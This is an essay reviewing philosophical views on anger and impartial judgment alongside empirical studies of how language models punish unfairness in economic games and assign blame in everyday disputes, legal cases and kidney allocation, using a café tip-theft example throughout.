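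Callard's claim that nobody can occupy both points of view at once rests mainly on introspection, and people can remember what they thought when they were angry and compare it with what they think now, as she does in the essay. But even a weaker version of the claim matters for AI. She posted the present partly because her young son, who didn't share her anger, was walking beside her. A furious employee might similarly benefit from a calm advisor, while an owner who shrugs off the theft might benefit more from an angry one. If everybody consulted the same calm system, they would all get only one of the perspectives that Callard thinks justice requires.

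Adam Smith was more optimistic about moderating anger. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argues that resentment is proper to the degree that an impartial spectator, an informed observer with nothing at stake, would share it. The spectator imagines being the employee, but imagined anger is weaker than real anger, so the employee has to calm down to a level the spectator can share. The spectator also imagines being the manager, who fears punishment, and this lowers the acceptable level further. Smith thought anger could also be too weak, and that people who meekly put up with insults become contemptible. The spectator can also be angrier than the victim. Smith's example is murder, where spectators feel the resentment that the dead cannot. By the same reasoning, the theft would still merit indignation even if the staff were too intimidated to feel any.

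An AI could use Smith's test without feeling anything, by predicting how much of the employee's resentment a well-informed and impartial person would share. This is a form of modelling outrage. But the test would not determine what penalty the AI should recommend. Spectators who shared exactly the same resentment would still have to turn it into a number of days or pounds, as jurors do when they set punitive damages.

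### An observer without passions

The philosopher Roderick Firth developed a related idea into a theory of what moral statements mean. *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) argues that calling the theft wrong means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with disapproval. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. A dispassionate observer can still disapprove of things, because by "dispassionate" Firth meant free of emotions directed at particular people as such, like jealousy and personal hatred. The observer couldn't hate this manager, but could disapprove of anyone who did what the manager did.

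*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software modelled on Firth's observer, but interprets "dispassionate" more strictly than Firth does, as unaffected by any emotion, including love and compassion. Users would tell the advisor their moral values, or answer questions from which it could work them out. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those values. Given the same values and facts, it would always give the same advice. Firth's observer sets one standard for everyone, but this advisor's recommendations would depend on the user's principles, within limits that stop it from, say, advising people to kill or steal.

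Giubilini and Savulescu answer the objection that morality needs emotion by arguing that a software advisor could do some of the work emotions do, with less bias. Emotions serve as shortcuts when people can't think everything through, and they draw attention to morally important features of a situation. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the advisor couldn't replace the feeling of approval that some theories equate with moral belief, and that emotions connect judgment to action. The human user would supply the approval and the motivation to act. The advisor could still tell users when anger is an appropriate response to an injustice, and Giubilini and Savulescu argue that a reliable answer requires a dispassionate point of view. Srinivasan's conditions for apt anger partly support this argument, since an advisor could check each condition without being angry.

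The advisor's weak point is the user's input. If the employee answers its questions while furious, the advisor may record a momentary wish for harsh punishment as a moral principle and apply it consistently for years. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make users reconsider their principles, but harsh advice won't surprise someone who is already angry. A rule against recommending murder won't stop the advisor from recommending an excessive fine. A language model may also sound dispassionate without being so, unlike their advisor, which would be dispassionate by design.

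### Does a calm judge miss a fact?

Callard thinks a calm judge sometimes fails to grasp how wrong an act is. In the Bible, Cain murders Abel and then asks whether he is his brother's keeper, and God angrily replies that Abel's blood is crying out from the soil. On Callard's reading, Cain can't fully grasp how wrong the murder was, and God's anger is a way of grasping it. Prinz, in *How Anger Goes Wrong*, presents a more radical view from the "sentimentalist" tradition, which holds that morality comes from human responses rather than the objective world. On this view, nothing would be wrong in a world without anger, and an assault would be no different from any other collision.

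The best case for anger is that someone can know the facts of a wrong without grasping how serious it is. Two people can know that the manager took £4,000 over a year from low-paid staff, and only one of them may grasp how much that matters. Anger can also help people notice a wrong. Srinivasan cites Lorde and other feminist writers who argue that women's anger helps them see their oppression more clearly. In the café, the staff might be angry about the way the manager jokes about tips before anyone can explain what is wrong with it. A judge who looks only for violations of recognised rules would overlook the problem.

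The other side can use Srinivasan's own example. The person who is unmoved by injustice has all the correct moral beliefs, so whatever she lacks is not a fact. Similarly, a colour-blind chemist can use instruments to establish that a liquid is red. Even if the sentimentalists are right, a calm judge can study people's responses as facts. The judge would need to know what well-informed, impartial people would be angry about, and could know this without being angry. Anger can also keep a judge from seeing the facts, as it did with Piso.

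This second answer is stronger as an account of what a judge needs in order to know that something is wrong, but it doesn't explain how anyone finds out. Srinivasan stipulates that the cold person's beliefs are correct. Real people probably notice some wrongs only because they or others got angry. An advisor can learn of these wrongs by treating other people's anger as evidence that something may be wrong and looking into the cause. That is a good reason for an AI to model outrage, but a much weaker reason to let outrage influence its verdict. The hardest cases are wrongs that nobody has described yet, which an advisor without indignation may not recognise until somebody else gets angry about them.

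## Do language models punish unfairness as people do?

Philosophers imagine ideal observers, but researchers can give a language model the observer's role in an economic game and see whom it punishes. Hao Liu and colleagues did this in *Outraged AI*, comparing 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, or agents, over 796,100 decisions. They concluded that models use emotion to guide punishment, sometimes more strongly than people do. The experiment clearly shows that the models punished more often than people did, but it gives much weaker evidence that emotion was the reason.

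The agents came from four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model played the game 1,017 times, each time in the role of a different human participant.

### How a round works

The game adapts the one Fehr and Fischbacher used. Two players have earned 30 points together, and the first decides how to split them. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in the first player's favour, and the second player has to accept it. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or punish the first player by taking away all of that player's points. Punishing costs the observer 0 to 9 points, depending on the round. Observers rate how pleasant their feelings are and how aroused they are, on scales from −100 to 100, when they see the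 split and again after they decide. Each observer plays 60 rounds, one for each combination of the six splits and ten costs.

Suppose the first player keeps 18 points and gives away 12, and punishing uses 4 of the observer's points. The observer might rate this at −30 for pleasantness and 40 for arousal. If the observer accepts, the first player finishes with 18 points, the recipient with 12 and the observer with 10. If the observer punishes, they finish with 0, 12 and 6. The observer then gives a second pair of ratings.

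Unlike Fehr and Fischbacher's third parties, these observers could not choose the size of the penalty. A punished player who had kept 16 points lost all of them, just like one who had kept 20. The game therefore measures how readily observers punish but not whether they would choose a proportionate penalty.

### How often the models punished

People punished in 35% of rounds, o3-mini in 68%, R1 in 79%, V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. The table shows how often each punished at the lowest and highest costs, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

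| Split | Cost | People | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 0 | 20% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 42% |
| 15:15 | 9 | 7% | 1% | 8% | 0% | 57% |
| 16:14 | 0 | 39% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 70% |
| 16:14 | 9 | 9% | 35% | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| 20:10 | 0 | 84% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 20:10 | 9 | 32% | 82% | 90% | 100% | 99% |

People punished more often as the split became more unequal. When punishing was free, o3-mini, R1 and V3 almost always punished a player who kept just one point more than half, so their punishment rate had little room to rise with greater unfairness. Liu and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. These models punished more often than people did, but the degree of unfairness changed their rate less.

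That description fits V3 best. When punishing cost 9 points, o3-mini punished 35% of the smallest inequalities and 82% of the largest, so it was harsher than people but still distinguished between minor and serious unfairness. GPT-3.5 often punished players who had split the points equally, and did so more often when punishing cost 9 points than when it was free, which makes it hard to interpret its results as enforcing fairness.

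The threshold may also come from the models' instructions, which stated that giving away exactly 15 might indicate a fair distribution and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair". People saw similar instructions on screen but may think 16:14 is close enough, while a model may treat the wording as a rule about whom to punish.

### How much did cost matter?

The researchers trained a program to predict each punishment decision from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the observer's first two ratings, then estimated how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Cost contributed 31% for people, 27% for o3-mini, 21% for R1 and 11% for V3. It therefore had less influence on the models' decisions, though the difference between o3-mini and people was small. Cost contributed 28% for GPT-3.5, but that model punished more when the cost was higher.

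Strangely, the cost of punishing affected the models' decisions, even though they had no use for points. People had little at stake either. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most anyone could spend on punishing in one round was about one US cent, yet people still punished much less when it cost more. A model that does the same is presumably imitating how people treat costs.

This matters for advice because the user, not the AI, bears the consequences of following it. The café employee could lose shifts for confronting the manager. An advisor that thinks every unfair act calls for punishment, and gives little weight to what the punisher might lose, could persuade the employee to take a risk they had good reason to avoid.

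### Did feelings drive the punishment?

After unfair splits, people's average pleasantness rating was about −4, which is close to neutral. The models' averages were about −22 for V3, −30 for o3-mini, −44 for GPT-3.5 and −52 for R1. The models' ratings suggest much more displeasure than people reported, but not necessarily anger, because fear and disgust are also unpleasant and arousing.

When splits were unfair, observers who gave more negative ratings punished more. With cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.44 for V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. Higher arousal also went with more punishment, with correlations of 0.69 for o3-mini, 0.62 for R1, 0.41 for V3, 0.19 for people and 0.09 for GPT-3.5.

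Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of unfairness's effect on punishment went through these feelings. Taking about 1.4 more points from the second player raised people's rate of punishment through their feelings by 3.6 percentage points when punishing was cheap and 2.0 percentage points when it was expensive. For the reasoning models, this effect grew with the cost of punishing, from 3.9 to 11.7 percentage points for o3-mini and from 0.6 to 2.9 for R1. The researchers suggest that simulated emotion influences these models more when punishing is expensive.

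There is a simpler explanation for the reversal, which could arise even if cost had no effect on how emotion works in either group. When punishing was cheap, o3-mini punished nearly every unfair split, so its feelings could explain almost no variation in its decisions. At high cost it punished some unfair splits and accepted others, which left more variation for feelings to explain. People's decisions, by contrast, varied more with unfairness when punishing was cheap.

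People rated their feelings before they learned the cost, while the models received the split and the cost together and gave all their ratings and their decision in a single line. V3's first ratings became more negative as the cost rose, so they weren't just reactions to the split. A reasoning model could also settle on a decision in its intermediate steps and then report feelings to match. A strong correlation between the two would then show only that its answers were consistent.

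In *Crocodile Tears*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, leading models reported feeling conflicted about difficult ethical trade-offs but then made sweeping, decisive choices. This is another reason not to take a model's reported feelings at face value, since they can evidently have little to do with what it chooses.

### What happens when researchers ask about feelings?

A better test is to vary whether observers report their feelings and see whether their decisions change. Liu and colleagues had the same 4,068 agents play without rating their emotions. They also observed 76 people before, during and after a series of rounds in which the participants rated their feelings.

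Asking about feelings roughly doubled people's odds of punishing (the chance that they punished divided by the chance that they didn't). It had about the same effect on o3-mini, but raised the odds about fivefold for R1, elevenfold for V3 and more than a hundredfold for GPT-3.5. It also made the models less sensitive to cost.

The finding about people seems to conflict with two earlier ones. Xiao and Houser's participants punished less when they could write to the person who had treated them unfairly, and other research suggests that naming an irrelevant feeling weakens its influence. But in this study nobody else received the ratings, and the feeling was about the case itself. Focusing on that feeling may have made the unfairness harder to ignore.

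Asking the models to rate their feelings did more than draw their attention to emotion. The request also included a sample answer in which an unhappy observer rated their feelings at −33, chose to punish, and then felt better, with a rating of 24. Models often copy examples. The instructions for agents that did not rate their feelings also used punishing as the sample decision, but without any ratings.

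The sample answer could also explain why punishing seemed to make the models feel better. People's pleasantness ratings rose by about 19 points when they punished, almost exactly as much as when they accepted the split. R1's rose by about 70 points after punishing and 38 after accepting. The researchers compare this to the "warm glow" people get from helping others, but the increase also resembles the 57-point rise in the sample answer.

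To check whether any extra task would increase punishment, the researchers had another 66 people solve simple sums and mark the answers on the same kind of grid. These people did not punish significantly more than before, which supports the finding about people, but the researchers report no results from models that did the sums. GPT-3.5 and V3, which don't write out intermediate steps, had the largest increases, so writing something before the decision may have been enough to change it.

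This experiment does not rule out the possibility that the models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. In human writing, people who say they are upset about unfairness often go on to punish it, so asking a model about its feelings could make it reproduce that pattern without any intermediate emotional state. The experiment does show that an apparently harmless question can make a model's decisions harsher. An AI may therefore recommend a different penalty if it first asks itself how outrageous a case is.

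### Whose outrage did the agents show?

Each agent received a description of the person it was paired with, including their age, gender and scores on several psychological tests. One score measured their sensitivity to injustice, and the instructions explained that higher scores meant greater sensitivity. The instructions also told the agent to forget that it was an AI and be that person.

An agent that followed these instructions modelled people's outrage badly, since the people it imitated reported almost neutral feelings and left most splits unpunished. The descriptions could also have produced part of the correlation between feelings and punishment. A model told that someone is highly sensitive to injustice may both rate that person's feelings as more negative and choose to punish more often.

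The researchers repeated the experiment without the character descriptions. The models still punished often, from 75% of rounds for o3-mini to 85% for GPT-3.5, so role-playing doesn't explain the high rates. But cost contributed 44% to the predictions of o3-mini's decisions, more than the two emotion ratings combined and more than it had contributed for people. The study's broader claim that models prioritise emotion over cost is therefore wrong for o3-mini when it isn't playing a character, though it still holds for R1 and V3.

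R1's written reasoning contained more angry words when R1 punished than when it accepted, with average scores of 8.3 and 4.9. This is some evidence about anger, but R1 was describing how a particular person would react, and it could do that without being angry itself.

### Do models punish in other games?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models without assigning them characters or asking about feelings. When the models acted as third parties, GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 100, DeepSeek-V3 in 95 and DeepSeek-R1 in 100.

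OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished in only 59 trials, and the reasoning version of Gemini in 81. Li and Shirado think reasoning makes models follow their own narrow interests, since o1 also contributed to a common pool in only 20 trials, compared with 96 for GPT-4o. But reasoning made DeepSeek and Claude punish less when they were victims and more when they were third parties.

GPT-4o punished far less often when it was the victim (13 of 100 trials) than when someone else was. Fehr and Fischbacher's participants, by contrast, punished more as victims. Perhaps training a model to be accommodating makes it tolerate its own losses but not those of others, though Gemini 2.0 Flash always punished in both roles.

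More recent evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject an unfair offer only by giving up their own share. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the smallest share that a responder should accept. The average answer was 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for the larger of two Llama models, 12% for Gemma, 16% for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, 36% for the smaller Llama and 47% for Mistral. If the café manager offered staff £200 out of £1,000 in missing tips, and refusing meant getting nothing, GPT-5 mini would probably advise them to take it and Mistral to refuse.

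The answers also depended on whom the model was acting for. The smaller Llama generally demanded at least half, but would accept very little when playing for itself against another AI. How a model plays therefore does not reliably predict how it will advise a person.

These games are famous, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which examined whether induced emotions changed how often models rejected unfair offers, suggests that consistent results may reflect how well the training data cover the game. A model that has learned what experiments found about ultimatum offers may not respond to an unfair employer in the same way.

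Models also differ from people in repeated games, where punishment has time to change behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models choose each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to punish one another, and found that reasoning models became free riders. In a similar public goods game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose over the rounds, while people's declined. Researchers can learn little about whether punishment by models would sustain cooperation when there is no decline for it to stop.

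These results give no single answer to how harshly language models punish. The four models tested in *Outraged AI* came out between January 2024 and May 2025, and newer models may behave differently. GPT-4o was lenient as a victim but severe as a third party, so GPT-5 mini's willingness to accept unfair offers doesn't show that newer models are lenient observers. Predicting how a current model will advise the café employee requires testing it on similar cases.

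People may not object if an AI refuses an unfair deal for them, even though they lose the money they were offered. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so.

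## How do language models assign blame in everyday and legal cases?

Written cases are harder to judge than economic games, where everyone can see who kept the points and an observer only has to decide whether to punish. The café employee's message, for example, is one person's account of a dispute, without the manager's side. Researchers have given models written cases ranging from family quarrels to war crimes and compared the models' verdicts with people's.

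### Everyday quarrels

Members of the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole" describe a conflict in their lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The most popular comment determines the official verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 of these posts, along with the community's definitions of the verdicts.

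The table shows how often Reddit users and the models blamed only one side. The last column shows how closely each model agreed with Reddit users about individual posts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 agreement no better than chance, and a negative score systematic disagreement.

| | Only the other person at fault | Only the poster at fault | Agreement with Redditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 76.4% | 17.0% | – |
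| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 |

The models differed from Redditors in opposite directions. Llama 2 blamed the poster alone in most cases, while Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 rarely did. Mistral usually found both people at fault (36%) or neither (39%). GPT-4 gave each verdict about as often as Redditors did, but its agreement score was still low, so it often reached a different verdict on a particular post.

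In this community, a verdict that the poster is not at fault means that the other person is, so calling Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 lenient would be a mistake. If the café employee asked one of these models whether it was wrong to shout at the manager, an answer that cleared the employee would also blame the manager, who has had no chance to reply.

Some of the differences were stable. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, whereas Llama 2 often changed its answer. The models' verdicts were also more informative together than separately. The more models that agreed on "at fault" or "not at fault", the larger the share of Redditors who had given the same verdict. Averaging over models seems to cancel some of their individual quirks.

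Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained software to detect moral themes in the explanations. The models mentioned feelings less often and fairness more often than Redditors did. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku mentioned feelings, they were much less likely to clear the poster of blame. They may have mentioned feelings mainly when the poster had hurt someone, so this doesn't show that considering feelings made their judgments harsher.

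In one post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asks her sibling to buy her emergency contraception, and the sibling tells her to do it herself. The top commenter was furious because the refusal risked an unwanted pregnancy to teach a lesson in confidence. The seven models split between four verdicts, and most treated the case as an ordinary conflict between supporting someone and encouraging their independence. They overlooked a fact about the stakes rather than a feeling. The commenter's anger may have come from noticing that fact or helped them notice it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post partly because it divided the models so much, so it isn't typical.

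All seven models are now old, and the three smallest were among those whose judgments differed most from Redditors'. Redditors' judgments are also a questionable standard, because the top comment may be popular for being funny or fierce. The study is better evidence that models differ from one another than that any of them judged badly.

### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people. Their first study, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285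 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models usually favoured inaction in moral dilemmas, and did so more than people. They were also more altruistic than people in social dilemmas, where self-interest conflicts with the common good.

In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues confirmed the omission bias and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when rephrasing the question made "no" recommend the opposite action. People did not show this tendency. A model with this bias might tell the café employee not to report the manager if asked "Should I report this?", and not to keep quiet if asked "Should I keep quiet?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes Maier's warning against relying uncritically on such advice.

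In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a larger test that separates a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. Each dilemma comes in two versions. In one pair, the first version asks whether to have a friend put down a badly injured deer, and the second asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. The omission bias rate is the share of pairs answered "no" both times.

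Across 218 pairs, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Within each family, larger models had lower rates, such as 11% for the larger Llama 3.1 and 49% for the smaller one. But Lee and colleagues had selected contested dilemmas. In random samples from all the dilemmas they wrote, the models averaged 17%, compared with 30% in the selected set. They also didn't test people, so the results don't show whether newer models still have more omission bias than humans.

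A low rate doesn't guarantee consistency either. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs, which is just as contradictory. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but that the reduction could come with more of this opposite error.

Omission bias can make a model look harsh or lenient depending on what will happen if nobody intervenes. If the café owner has already scheduled the manager's dismissal, a model biased toward inaction will advise letting it go ahead. If the owner is still deciding, the same model will advise against dismissal. Whether the manager is dismissed would then depend on when the owner asked, even though the theft and the evidence were the same.

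### Victims and prestige

Legal cases also include details that can affect a verdict without bearing on guilt, such as how likeable the victim is or where the defendant works. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested the effect of two such details on five models from 2025: two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

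The first was the virtuous victim effect, people's tendency to think better of a person's character because someone has wronged them. One explanation is that it motivates others to help the victim and punish the offender. In one of Liu's stories, a student called Ariana borrows Lucia's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's character between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when Ariana broke it. In an earlier experiment with people, the difference was 0.5. Most of the models therefore favoured victims more than people did. Liu did not ask what should happen to Ariana, so the result doesn't show that this made the models more punitive.

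People rate a sexual assault victim's character about 0.9 points lower if she had earlier consented to some intimacy. Liu found no such difference in the models' ratings. However, only the two ChatGPT versions rated both kinds of victim, and they gave both the highest possible score, which may have hidden a difference.

Liu also tested halo effects, in which prestige affects an unrelated judgment. The direction isn't always favourable to the prestigious party:

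| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for discrimination by a prestigious company, relative to an ordinary one | 3 times as much | about 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| Extra sentence for a doctor who embezzled, relative to a receptionist | 8 months | from 3 months less to 13 months more |
| Increase in the likelihood of a death sentence, on a ten-point scale, when a defence expert came from Ohio State rather than Yale | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

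On average, prestige affected the models less than it affected people. But Liu used only about ten answers per model for each version of a case. Liu also took the human figures from earlier studies with different stories, which could explain some of the gap.

The models' answers also varied a lot. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. Like jurors setting punitive damages, the models seem to have no fixed scale for such numbers, and one model's answers can vary as widely as those of a group of people.

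### When the defendant speaks

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, tested whether defendants can reduce the blame they receive from simulated jurors by explaining or apologising. Wu had 20 recent models play 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented American criminal cases. The jurors chose a charge or an acquittal with and without a statement in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse or combined these. An expert had scored the severity of each outcome from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the gravest crimes.

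Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. In most models, changed verdicts were more often harsher than milder, and average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, gave a harsher verdict in 14% of comparisons and a milder one in 8%. The average changes were small, ranging from a rise of 0.59 points for Qwen3 to a fall of 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash. A small average change can still include a few large ones, such as from acquittal to manslaughter.

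Some simulated jurors treated regret as an admission of guilt, but remorse doesn't explain the overall pattern. A lawyer rated how remorseful each statement was. Of the 20 models, a sizeable minority tended to give milder verdicts when the statement was more remorseful, Grok and a few GPT models tended to give harsher ones, and about half showed no clear difference.

The statements conveyed facts as well as emotion. In one case, a woman accused of killing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. This supports a claim of self-defence, but she also comes close to admitting that she stabbed him. A juror who becomes harsher after hearing it may be responding to evidence rather than punishing her for showing emotion. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare an emotional statement with a flat one containing the same admissions.

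Wu asked 12 Americans without legal training to judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the defendants' statements. Their verdicts became 0.29 points more severe on average, and 70% stayed the same. On the same cases, 16 of the 20 models became more severe, 12 of them by more than the people did. So defendants' statements can backfire with people too. But a sample of 12 is too small to establish that models overreact, and the participants may have kept to their first verdicts to seem consistent.

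Models were generally harsher when they played conservative jurors than when they played liberal ones. They were also milder towards defendants whose background suited the juror's politics. The 12 human participants were nearly all politically moderate, so Wu couldn't check whether they showed the same pattern. Because the models were imitating particular people, these results are little evidence of how the same models would answer the café employee in their own voice.

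### Precedent and sympathy

Models acting as judges can respond to sympathy very differently from models acting as jurors. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on the same issue). 31 American federal judges and a group of law students had taken part in the original experiment, designed by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

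Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions much more than precedent did, while GPT-4o and the students were influenced mainly by precedent. According to *Study* (Mousicos, 2025), GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. The evidence about the judges is less certain because there were only 31 of them, or about eight for each of the four versions of the case.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, since the formalism could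 come from training instead.

Posner gave this kind of explanation in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. Judges' published opinions give formal legal reasons, even when other considerations influenced the decision. A model trained on those opinions learns this "official story", as Posner calls it, but not the motives behind it. If he is right, GPT-4o reproduces judges' written reasoning more faithfully than their actual decision-making.

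Posner thinks experienced judges' departures from the rules may be part of good judgment. Sympathy can alert a judge to an injustice the rules didn't anticipate. But a war criminal's likeable personality is no reason to overturn a lawful conviction, and judges can also be influenced by things as irrelevant as football results. The experiment shows that judges and GPT-4o respond to different things, but it doesn't show which decides better. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o is severe, because ignoring sympathy means disregarding a defendant's unattractive traits as well as the appealing ones.

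A model that ignores sympathy can still be swayed by other irrelevant details. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court judgments, changing details such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. They found widespread inconsistency and bias in sentencing, especially in response to demographic details. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer.

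Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, possibly because learning how courts sentence includes learning their biases. Hu and colleagues knew what the courts had decided, but not what the same judges would have done if a male defendant had been a woman, so they couldn't directly compare the size of the models' biases with the judges'.

Models can reproduce laypeople's legal intuitions even when those depart from legal doctrine. In Arbel (2026), *The Generative Reasonable Person*, models judging negligence, like laypeople, gave more weight to what people usually do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. By that standard, a café owner who never checks the tip ledger would seem less careless if other owners don't check theirs either. So not every model is strictly formalist in every legal task.

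### From blame to consequences

People usually blame someone partly to decide what should happen next. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, examined whether models connect blame to consequences as people do. They gave models a case in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or took drugs. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, which made 19 versions. The human answers came from an earlier study.

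Models and people gave almost identical average ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But about 68% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while reasoning models did so in only 9% of their answers and other models in 25%. Most of the models chose to decide at random. Models also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

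Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning in cases where a model had rated Patient B highly responsible and then chosen at random. Most of this reasoning acknowledged Patient B's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. Turning on reasoning made five of the seven models assign more responsibility, but didn't give responsibility more weight in the decision.

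Models were less likely than people to say that Patient B was "at fault" for not getting the kidney, even when they agreed that Patient B was "responsible". People made little distinction between the two words. Someone comparing an AI's judgments with their own could therefore find agreement or disagreement depending on which word they used.

The models also assigned Patient B much less responsibility and fault when Patient B had no easy way to learn that the behaviour could damage the kidneys, while people's ratings barely changed. In non-reasoning models, the share of answers favouring Patient A fell from 37% when Patient B knew the risk to 13% when Patient B could not easily learn about it. The models' judgments closely matched Malle's account of blame, in which people consider whether someone could have prevented the outcome, and matched it better than people's own ratings did.

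A random choice is lenient only towards Patient B and halves Patient A's chance of getting the kidney, so it doesn't show that models are more lenient than people. Doctors ration kidneys because there are too few of them, so going without a transplant is not a punishment. Patient B has wronged nobody else, unlike a manager who steals tips, and the models might give responsibility more weight if there were a victim.

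### How far can wording change the result?

Cheung and colleagues' finding about "no" answers complicates the other comparisons. If the form of a question can change a model's verdict, an apparent moral difference between models and people may only reflect how they respond to that form.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work in which models chose between two options. They found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' judgments, and that the way researchers had presented the options had biased the earlier results. They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Hosseini and colleagues cite related work by Schröder and colleagues, who found that small rewordings made models' answers match people's less closely.

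Wording affects people's verdicts too, as the experiments with graphic descriptions show, but a graphic description at least gives readers a more vivid picture of the harm. Changing a label from "Case 1" to "(A)" adds nothing that anyone could take as a reason for a different verdict, so if the verdict changes, the original one was weak evidence of a moral preference.

Some findings hold up under such checks. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the option to decide randomly with phrases such as "flip a coin", and also asked each question in a separate conversation. The models still mostly chose at random. In a similar setting, however, Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their case, in which the patients were identical apart from the behaviour. So although their result held when the wording changed, it may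 not hold when the facts differ, as they always do in real cases.

Asking a model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In the kidney study, individual models often gave the same answer in most of their sessions. Ten sessions with one model therefore provide less variety than ten human participants, and a precise average may show only that the model answers one form of the question consistently.

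### Is there a general bias towards severity?

Existing results suggest that language models do not have a general bias towards severity, though few researchers have tested this directly. With such a bias, a model that was harsher than people in one task would tend to be harsher in others. In the kidney study and a similar one about lung cancer, Claude Haiku without reasoning chose randomly every time. When the treatment was a hip replacement, it favoured the patient who had never smoked in 85% of trials. A single level of severity cannot explain this difference. The hip case said that smoking complicates recovery, so the model may have been considering who would benefit more rather than who deserved treatment.

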